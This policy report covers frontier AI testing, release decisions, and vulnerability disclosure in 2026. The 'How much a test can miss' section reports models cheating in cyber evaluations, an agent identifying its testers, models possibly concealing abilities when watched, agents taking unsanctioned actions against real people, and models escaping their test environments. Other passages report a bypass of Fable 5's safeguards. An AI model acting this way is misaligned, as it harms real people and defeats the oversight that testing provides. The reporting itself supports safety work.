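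In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI range that simulated a small, weakly defended company. The institute then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, which contained a weak path for models to find, Zero Energy had stronger security and no deliberate way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

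Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models experimented and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, the institute's head, wrote on the day of publication, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

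Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence of a high success rate, despite the small number of runs. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve, so the true rate is probably higher. But the test measured what the models could do under favourable conditions. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

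OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", the highest level on its own scale of cyber risk, and AISI's results supported that rating with evidence from outside the company. Drawing on the same results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their defences immediately, but that advice came late. AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched it within days. AISI published its results on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch, so a hospital that waited for them had no time to prepare before the launch.

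Most of the effort in this kind of testing seems to go into building the test. Building the network took five months, while running the test took four days. At the median price, twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost only about $2,000. An institute therefore has to start work on a test long before it knows which models it will be used on, and a single new model can make the test too easy.

### What only a state can add

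Developers also often hire private organisations to test their models. A government is most useful where it has knowledge that private testers are not allowed to have.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is secret as soon as anyone produces it, even outside the government. If Claude gave a plausible answer to a question about weapon design, most of Anthropic's staff would have no lawful way to check whether it was right. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, has staff who could check it.

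Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration began working together in April 2024. The agency tested Claude in a classified computing environment, where its experts could ask questions and judge the answers without exposing any secrets. It then gave Anthropic a set of warning signs that separate worrying questions from ordinary ones about nuclear power or medicine, and Anthropic used them to build a classifier that recognises dangerous conversations. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had sorted 96% of conversations correctly in early tests, and that the company was already using it to monitor Claude.

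As with a tearline, the company got something it could use without receiving the secrets behind it. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. They cannot see the NNSA's questions, and a high score on prepared conversations does not show how well the classifier works against someone trying to evade it.

CAISI tries to make this kind of knowledge available for other dangers. Its 2026 agreements allow testing in classified environments. It also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies who give it regular feedback. Executive Order 14409 also depends on such expertise, because its threshold for cyber capabilities is classified.

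A government institute can also compare models from different companies. Anthropic and OpenAI staff do not normally see each other's unreleased models, but an institute with access to both can tell whether a new capability is limited to one developer or about to appear across the industry. Officials need that information to estimate how soon a rival developer will release the same capability.

### How much a test can miss

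It is easier to show that a model can do something than that it cannot. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but it might have done better with more time or better tools. UK AISI has found that the usual limits on computing power during a test lower a model's measured ability, and that the model can solve harder tasks when testers raise those limits. Testers also have to try the model with different supporting software and read long records of its work to see whether it failed because of its own weakness or a fault in the test. If they have only a few days before a launch, they will probably miss some of what the model can do.

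Rare failures are harder still to rule out. Suppose a model does something dangerous in a fraction *p* of cases. If testers run *n* independent trials, the chance that they see nothing wrong is

**(1 − p)ⁿ**

If a model fails on a fraction *p* of requests, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3 divided by *n*. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that it is below one in a thousand, they need about 3,000 such trials. A model that fails once in 10,000 requests would usually pass either test, but if customers made ten million requests a day, it would fail about a thousand times a day.

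The calculation depends on a model behaving the same way in a test as it does in use, and evidence against this is growing. In July 2026 AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. In an earlier experiment, the institute put an AI agent in an isolated test environment to see how much it could learn about its surroundings. The agent identified AISI by name and worked out who one of its human operators was. A model that can tell it is being tested might behave better than usual or hide an ability. AISI has compared ten methods for detecting such concealment.

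In October 2026, METR, a private organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The review examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and it was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

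METR is not a government body, but AISI and CAISI face the same difficulty. Their tests are best at measuring skills where success is easy to recognise, such as breaking into a network. They are much worse at showing how a model would behave when it believes nobody is watching. If a model seems safe mainly because its abilities are limited, that reason weakens as models become more capable, so a good result for one model provides little reassurance about the next.

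Testing can also cause harm. In 2026, during what AISI called a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on. The institute had underestimated what it was testing, as had the developers whose models escaped from their own tests that summer. AISI published an account of the incident and tightened the security of its test environment.

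### Staff and money

All of this takes more people and money than CAISI has. Congress provided it with $10 million for 2026. Some reports give its budget as $15 million because they include half of a $10 million loan that CAISI received over two years from a government technology fund.

| Budget | Amount |
|---|---|
| Money to set up the institute, 2024 | $10 million |
| President Biden's request for 2025 | $50 million |
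| Actual funding for 2026, with the loan | $15 million |
| President Trump's request for 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's estimate for a limited centre | $26 million a year |
| IFP's estimate for all its assigned work | $84 million a year |

The estimates come from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants Congress to give CAISI more money. IFP estimated the cost of the staff and computing needed for the tasks in the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. It estimated $24.6 million for designing tests and standards, and $13.7 million for running tests and following AI progress. The second item alone would use almost all of CAISI's present budget. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for about 43 people if CAISI spent nothing on computing or offices.

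An advocate's estimate can be too high, but other evidence also suggests a shortage. The administration's own request for 2027, prepared before the release of Mythos Preview, would nearly double CAISI's funding. The institute was short of money from the start. Congress cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10% in the year the institute received its first $10 million, according to ARI's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025). The Center for AI Policy's *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024) welcomed Biden's request for five times as much but called for more.

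CAISI's $10 million is about an eighth of the annual budget of Britain's AISI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's effort as a share of total government spending. By May 2024 AISI already had more than 30 technical researchers, and in December 2025 the British government called its testing team the largest of any government-backed AI body. Even so, City AM reported in September 2026 that several AISI staff had been signed off work with stress.

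The American government has trouble with hiring as well as money. Fewer than 1% of people who complete a doctorate in AI go into government, according to Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, quoted in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the administration reportedly pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, after four days in the job (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has done both jobs since then.

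In October the White House planned to take over three of the centre's senior officials, who would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By then the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A White House official said coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor. Critics told the Associated Press that testers so close to the president might soften their findings to suit the AI industry. Others thought the move could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, since access to the president may help testers get their warnings heard but make it harder to publish any he dislikes.

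The centre has also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) lists three recent evaluations, all of Chinese models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3). Wilson Center also found no public record of how US agencies use the results when they buy AI or protect infrastructure. Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers would be less willing to share an unreleased model if the centre might publish its weaknesses. But without published results, outsiders cannot tell how many of the more than 40 evaluations, if any, led to changes in the models.

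### Which government tests first

The leading American developers work with both institutes, so someone has to decide which one tests a model first. In 2024 the two tested together. According to *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026), a report in the London newspaper City AM, the US Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to keep their newest models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. A senior US official said the government wanted to be sure that American systems were secure before allies received the models, and called this its policy for every new frontier model.

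Anthropic did not give AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1. The company said that access was at first limited to US organisations and that it was working with the government to widen access. But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

The American position has some logic, because every additional organisation with an unreleased model adds to the risk of a leak, and the US government has the closest relationship with the companies. But the request would have made the better-funded institute test last. Testing one after the other also takes longer than testing at the same time. If a developer allows ten days before launch and the first government uses eight, the second has only two, even though its own hospitals and banks will face the model just as soon.

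On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). A month later AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Britain had regained its early access without any change in the law and could lose it just as easily, because both the developer and the US government have to be willing to allow it. Countries without such access have to rely on what the two institutes publish, and since the summer most of that has come from AISI.

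## Who decides when a model is released

Testers at AISI and CAISI can find a danger in a new model, but neither institute can block its release. Someone else has to make that decision, and in the United States in 2026 it was often unclear who. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after two weeks in which only customers the government had cleared could use it. Axios reported that the administration had approved the release. A White House official replied that the administration had not given permission and that OpenAI had not needed it.

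### Five ways to decide

Governments can take part in the decision in at least five ways. The table starts with the one that gives the state least power.

| Way of deciding | What the state can do | What happens if officials do nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company decision after consultation | Advise | The company releases the model | ChatGPT Agent, 2025 |
| Voluntary waiting period | Ask for time to examine the model | The company releases it when the time is up | Executive Order 14409, up to 30 days |
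| Government-selected early users | Influence or settle who gets the model first | Only the early users have it | GPT-5.6, June 2026 |
| Recall after release | Order the company to withdraw the model | The public keeps using it | Fable 5, June 2026 |
| Preclearance | Refuse permission | Nobody outside the company gets it | China's filing rules |

Officials are often short of staff or undecided. Under preclearance, a developer can't release a model until they approve it, so a delay has the same effect as a refusal. If officials can only recall models, a model stays available until they act, and they need a legal power to do so. The EU's AI Office has had such a power since August 2026, while the US government had to use export law.

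In practice these methods overlap, because how voluntary a request is depends on what officials can do to a company that refuses. For example, a company that knows the government can recall its model has a good reason to agree when officials ask it to wait.

### Preclearance in China

China has run a form of preclearance since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which covers almost any chatbot, the provider must assess its security and file it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Although the filing is formally a notice rather than a licence, in practice the CAC's provincial office and then its national office review it, and the company waits for a filing number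 before launching.

Early applicants waited for months. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and let invited users try it, but did not open it to everyone until 31 August, the same day as several competitors. The CAC accepted 238 services in 2024, which brought the total to 302. A company that builds an app on an already accepted model needs only a simpler registration with the local office.

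Applicants also know what they have to achieve. Under a technical standard from February 2024, a provider needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of them. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing by making a model that refuses everything. A national standard replaced this document in November 2025.

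China's experience is evidence that a state can approve hundreds of AI products before release without stopping the industry, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) mainly checks what a chatbot will say. The 2024 standard listed 31 risks, mostly about political content, discrimination, business misconduct and people's rights, so a model could pass and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. Testing for that ability is much harder than reading a sample of answers. The measures also exempt development and internal use, and they do not clearly cover a company that only publishes a model's weights. The CAC names the services it has accepted but not those it has rejected, and it does not publish its reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether its decisions reflect caution or favouritism.

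### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The third section of the US order of 2 June 2026 covers release and gave officials until 1 August to set up a process. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work. According to the text published by the White House, they must develop a classified benchmark to test for advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The process covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

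Attackers could learn from published tests, and a developer could use them to train a model to score just below the threshold. But because the tests are secret, developers cannot work out for themselves whether the order applies to a model. They have to ask, and the order lets them ask while the model is still in development.

The NSA's director then makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. It is not entirely clear from the wording whether the director sets the threshold, decides whether each model meets it, or does both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as both, and objects that the same official sets the standard and judges who meets it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes.

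Under the order, once a model has the designation, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", who get it before the public. Some early reports were unclear about this sequence. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), for example, described 30 days of access for both the government and some infrastructure operators. The partners do most of the repair work, but the order sets no minimum for how long they have the model before the public does. It also has no procedure for a case in which officials still think the model is dangerous at the end of the 30 days.

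The developer and the government choose the partners together. The order gives two aims for the choice, secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure, but it sets no criteria for choosing between, for example, a large bank and a chain of rural hospitals.

Section 3 ends with a clause providing that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The White House official who denied giving OpenAI permission pointed to this clause, which Axios described as a bar on mandatory licensing. The clause is narrower than that, because it restricts only what section 3 can authorise, and section 5 preserves the powers that other laws give to agencies. Section 5 also contains a standard clause under which the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not use the order to challenge a designation.

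The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, identified several ways the process could fail. Major developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks. Government computers holding details about unreleased models would also be a target for attackers. The order provided no new money, and the service questioned who would pay for some of the work.

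### The recall of Fable 5

Ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a power that section 5 had left unchanged. According to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), the department's directive of 12 June was the first use of US export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model that the public was already using. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which helps explain why the directive extended to Anthropic's own employees. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation and told AI companies to consider how they would check their users' nationality.

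The government's account comes mainly from David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. Sacks wrote that the administration then issued the order reluctantly. Other officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking the company to work with them.

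According to several news reports, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to senior officials on Thursday 11 June. One source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security and that it does not discuss the details. Amazon had mixed interests because it has invested in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models, but also builds its own.

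Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 on Friday afternoon. A person familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had 90 minutes to pull the model and had not been told earlier of a national security threat. Anthropic said the flaws in the demonstration it had reviewed were few, minor and already known. It also said that when it later tested other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, all of them could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report.

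These accounts are partly compatible. Amodei and senior officials talked before the order came, and both sides agree that somebody had found a gap in the safeguards, but they disagreed about how serious it was. The published evidence favours Anthropic, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic because the government has released none. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the technique, but Semafor could not establish why they suspected this. Anthropic said the White House had never raised it in their conversations.

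Nobody had agreed beforehand on how bad a gap had to be to justify a recall. Anthropic argued that if a narrow one were enough, no company could release a new frontier model, since none can make its safeguards perfect. A source told Axios that an agreed scale might have avoided the export controls altogether. Anthropic has since started to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on four points:

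- how much it adds to what existing tools can already do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work an attacker needs to put in
- how easily other people could find it

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first point. With a scale like this, officials could give a reason for a recall and the company could contest it. But the companies writing the scale may be tempted to make it lenient, because it could be used to recall their own models. The government would need its own experts to check the scale and the scores.

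The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The new classifier from that work also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

A recall affects people who are already using a model, and many of Fable 5's users lived in countries with no say in the decision. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using it. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. An export control is particularly likely to cause this reaction because it targets foreigners even when the danger is to everybody.

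Some observers thought the directive was a punishment. Kahn (2026) recounts in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, could not tell whether the directive was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, and called it "simply cartoonish". Sacks denied that it was linked to the Pentagon dispute. The security researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had brought the directive on itself by describing its product as a weapon.

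Two weeks later, officials restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 over the same kind of capability, which is some evidence that they did not hold a grudge against Anthropic. But they asked OpenAI to comply, whereas they had ordered Anthropic to, perhaps only because GPT-5.6 was not yet on sale. If the government published criteria for these decisions, outsiders could check whether officials were treating the two companies alike, and officials acting in good faith could answer the charge of favouritism.

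The case began with a warning from Amazon that led to a product being taken off the market within two days. This may also affect what developers tell the government in future. Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, warned that the directive could make them less open about their models.

### The gated release of GPT-5.6

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed and began releasing the model the next day, starting with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

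OpenAI did not place the model in its highest category of danger. In tests on the software behind Chrome and Firefox, the model found bugs and some components of an attack, but it did not build a complete working attack by itself. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI accepted the limited preview as the quickest way to a broad release but objected to making it the normal procedure, arguing that restricted access keeps the best tools from users, including the people who defend computer networks.

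During the preview, CAISI ran further tests and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The public release came 13 days after the preview began. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, after users had already had it for three days. Government intervention is much less disruptive before a launch than after it.

The administration maintains that OpenAI was free to refuse. The White House official told Axios that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, instead described the arrangement as "effectively a backdoor licensing regime" in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). Ball similarly complained about an "informal" system without consistent rules. A company that the government treats unfairly under such a system has no published criteria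 to cite and cannot appeal.

The one known refusal is the best evidence about whether a company can refuse. Politico reported that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily before they used export controls, according to Bove. Anthropic resisted, and the order followed. That same weekend, an administration official told Axios that any future model above the level of Mythos would need to go through the government before release, which is hard to reconcile with the later statement that companies decide for themselves. OpenAI had nearly two weeks to consider this before it received its own request. A second refusal might not have ended the same way, but a company's board would be unlikely to take the risk.

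The informal process had the advantage of speed. Altman called it very productive and said that both sides would learn from the first attempt. Asad Ramzanali, a technology official under President Biden, thought the effort to set rules was right for both companies and government in the circumstances, but added, "we should never have been here." He argued that the country might have had rules ready if it had passed technology laws like those in other countries. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, complained to Axios of "far too much confusion" about the White House's vetting, including among the developers.

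### The partner list and the unpublished framework

Early access to a model is valuable. A bank that gets a model before its competitors can repair its systems first and learn sooner what the model can do for its business. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called membership of the trusted partner programme possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

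At first, OpenAI sent officials the names of proposed customers and they gave feedback, which roughly fits the order's idea of a joint choice. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report, based on two people familiar with the matter, that by mid-July the administration was dictating which organisations could use the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies had previously chosen these organisations through their own programmes, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The White House still called participation voluntary.

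The government kept the rules for this process secret. Officials met their 1 August deadline for finishing the framework that section 3 required, and that month they showed it to a selected group of technology companies. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that they generally left out smaller and open-source developers. In September, a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, and backed by more than 25 organisations from the left and the right, asked the White House to publish the framework. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not done so.

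The letter's signatories argue that secrecy strengthens the largest companies. Those companies know what the government will ask for, can plan a launch around it, and can afford to send engineers to Washington for weeks. Even if few small companies ever build a covered frontier model, a company planning to publish a model's weights needs to know the rules more than anyone, because it cannot take the model back if officials object afterwards.

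Officials have good reasons to hide the tests (see section 3), but those reasons do not apply to the procedure. An attacker gains nothing from learning how many days a review takes, which office to call or how a hospital applies to become a partner.

In October, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, proposed a way to open up part of the process without publishing the tests. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A water company could see whether it qualified, and a rejected applicant could compare its case with the criteria. This may be the easiest of the proposed changes to the order to make, because it needs no new institution and reveals no secrets.

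The federation would also bring in outside assessors to evaluate models. The Defense Department would appoint some of its federally funded research and development centres, non-profit bodies that do long-term technical work for the government. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, home of the CERT centre that chipmakers left out of the Spectre and Meltdown repairs. These centres have secure buildings and staff experienced in cybersecurity. Their government agreements limit outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

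The federation concedes that an extra assessor takes time and money, but considers the cost manageable because the centres already work under contract to the Defense Department. The bigger limitation is that the NSA belongs to the same department. The centres would be well protected against pressure from a developer but much less so against pressure from the government, so the proposal deals better with regulatory capture than with political favour. Requiring the assessors to put any disagreement in writing, and sending a copy to the intelligence committees in Congress, would help guard against political favour.

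### The September accord

The accord that Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September instead leaves the release decision with each company and is meant to make the company examine itself more carefully. Mascellino describes four layers of control, and in December the companies agreed on dates for each.

| Layer | What the companies agreed to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on what models can do and how they behave | Announce a plan and timetable | 31 December 2026 |
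| | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team to check that the controls work | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Independent committee of the board | Aim to meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The controls are meant to cover cyber, biological and chemical risks. They are also meant to stop models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This second aim responds directly to the summer's test incidents. The controls go beyond the executive order because they apply during training as well as after release.

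The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The internal teams and auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, which must ensure that problems are fixed. If an auditor finds a serious fault a week before a launch, the directors decide what to do, and the accord gives the government no power to overrule them.

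The dates make the promises easier to check, because from 1 January anyone can ask the six companies who their auditors are. How much the auditors find will depend on what they can see and who can dismiss them. An auditor chosen and paid by the company it audits has a reason to keep that company happy, a familiar problem in financial accounting. The federation's assessors would avoid this problem because the government already funds them. The accord acknowledges that its measures may eventually belong in law.

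### Three bills in Congress

Congress could pass a law settling who decides when a model is released, and by early December its members had three serious proposals. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

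| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Release of a new model | Allowed unless the government blocks it | Only after approval | Allowed unless the government blocks it |
| Main difference from the others | No binding federal safety standards | Full licensing of advanced models | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for unintended actions by models |
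| Status in early December 2026 | Revision of a bill introduced in July | Introduced | Discussion draft |

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original on 23 July, and Trahan, a Democrat, cosponsored it. It required independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that varied by the developer's size. It also aimed to replace a patchwork of state rules with uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place and adds the power to block a model.

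Schiff's MONITOR Act would require preclearance. Hashim and colleagues observe that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That may be the best argument for it, because a company that has to get permission anyway is better off with a statute that sets out who gives it and on what grounds. The usual objection is that a licensing office gets blamed for a dangerous product it approved but seldom for a useful one it delayed, so it tends to delay. Preclearance would also need many more testers than CAISI can pay for now. Without them, models would either wait in a queue or be approved on the developer's own evidence.

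The SAFE AI Act would station government evaluators inside the companies, where they could see a model long before its launch and watch how employees use it. This would address the problem of internal use better than a review just before release. But inspectors who spend years inside a company may come to share its views. For this reason, the US nuclear regulator limits how long its resident inspectors can stay at one power plant. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if it became law in January 2027, it would have little effect before mid-2028.

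The companies have also been trying to shape the law. In October Politico published a draft bill Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Four months earlier, Anthropic had said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Having just lost its main product to an unexplained order, the company could reasonably want tighter limits on such orders. But it also had a large financial interest in those limits, and lawmakers who rely on the leading developers for technical advice may struggle to separate the two motives. Sacks has accused Anthropic of the opposite kind of regulatory capture, spreading fear of AI to obtain rules that suit it.

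Congress has been slow with much less ambitious measures. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The SAFE AI sponsors did not publish even an outline until 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their proposals.

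## Preparing infrastructure, regulators and the public

Delaying a model's release is useful only if other people use the time to prepare. The best-documented case is the nine weeks in 2026 between 7 April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and 9 June, when it released Fable 5 to everybody. Software companies used those weeks to look for flaws in their code, and bank supervisors used them to question banks. Schools, employers and election authorities had no such time to prepare before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

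### Project Glasswing

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain widely used software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, calls this differential access, which here means giving defenders a capability before potential attackers get it.

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

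On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they included power, water and healthcare organisations, which the first group had barely covered. Anthropic also wrote in the announcement that it still lacked safeguards strong enough for a general release, so a newly admitted water company probably would not have expected to have only a week to prepare. Fable 5 was public seven days later. Its extra safeguards made the preparations less urgent, though Amazon's researchers found a way past them within days.

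### From discovery to installation

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it and users install the repair. The clearest record of this chain concerns open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic has been scanning open-source projects with Mythos Preview and other Claude models, and Anthropic (2026) publishes a count for most stages. These were the figures on 2 November:

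| Stage | Flaws | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 37,966 | Claude lists possible flaws |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | An outside security firm tries to reproduce the flaw |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | The firm judges the flaw real |
| Reported | 5,087 | The maintainers receive a report, 1,862 times after outside review and 3,225 times directly from Anthropic |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | The maintainers reply |
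| Patched | 629 | The maintainers release a repair |
| Installed | Unknown | Users update their software |

The direct reports skip the outside review and may include false alarms.

The first bottleneck is review. The outside firms had examined about one in six of the possible flaws and confirmed 94% of the ones they examined. The unexamined findings may be less reliable, because Anthropic prioritises the most serious ones. There are also delays in reporting confirmed flaws. Some of the 4,147 that Anthropic had not passed on after review were duplicates or already known, but the company says it lacks the capacity to report many others.

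Fixing flaws is slower still. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by 22 May, when Anthropic first published its figures, the company had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97. Over the next 164 days, reports rose by about 3,500 and patches by 532, so the backlog of reported but unpatched flaws tripled from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear it, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The true position is probably somewhat better, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

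According to Anthropic, a serious bug takes two weeks to patch on average, but open-source maintainers have too many to fix at once, and some have asked the company to slow down. Maintainers were already struggling with a flood of AI-written bug reports. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes how the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports because checking them took too much work. Companies that own their code can patch it much faster. Customers using an Anthropic security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November.

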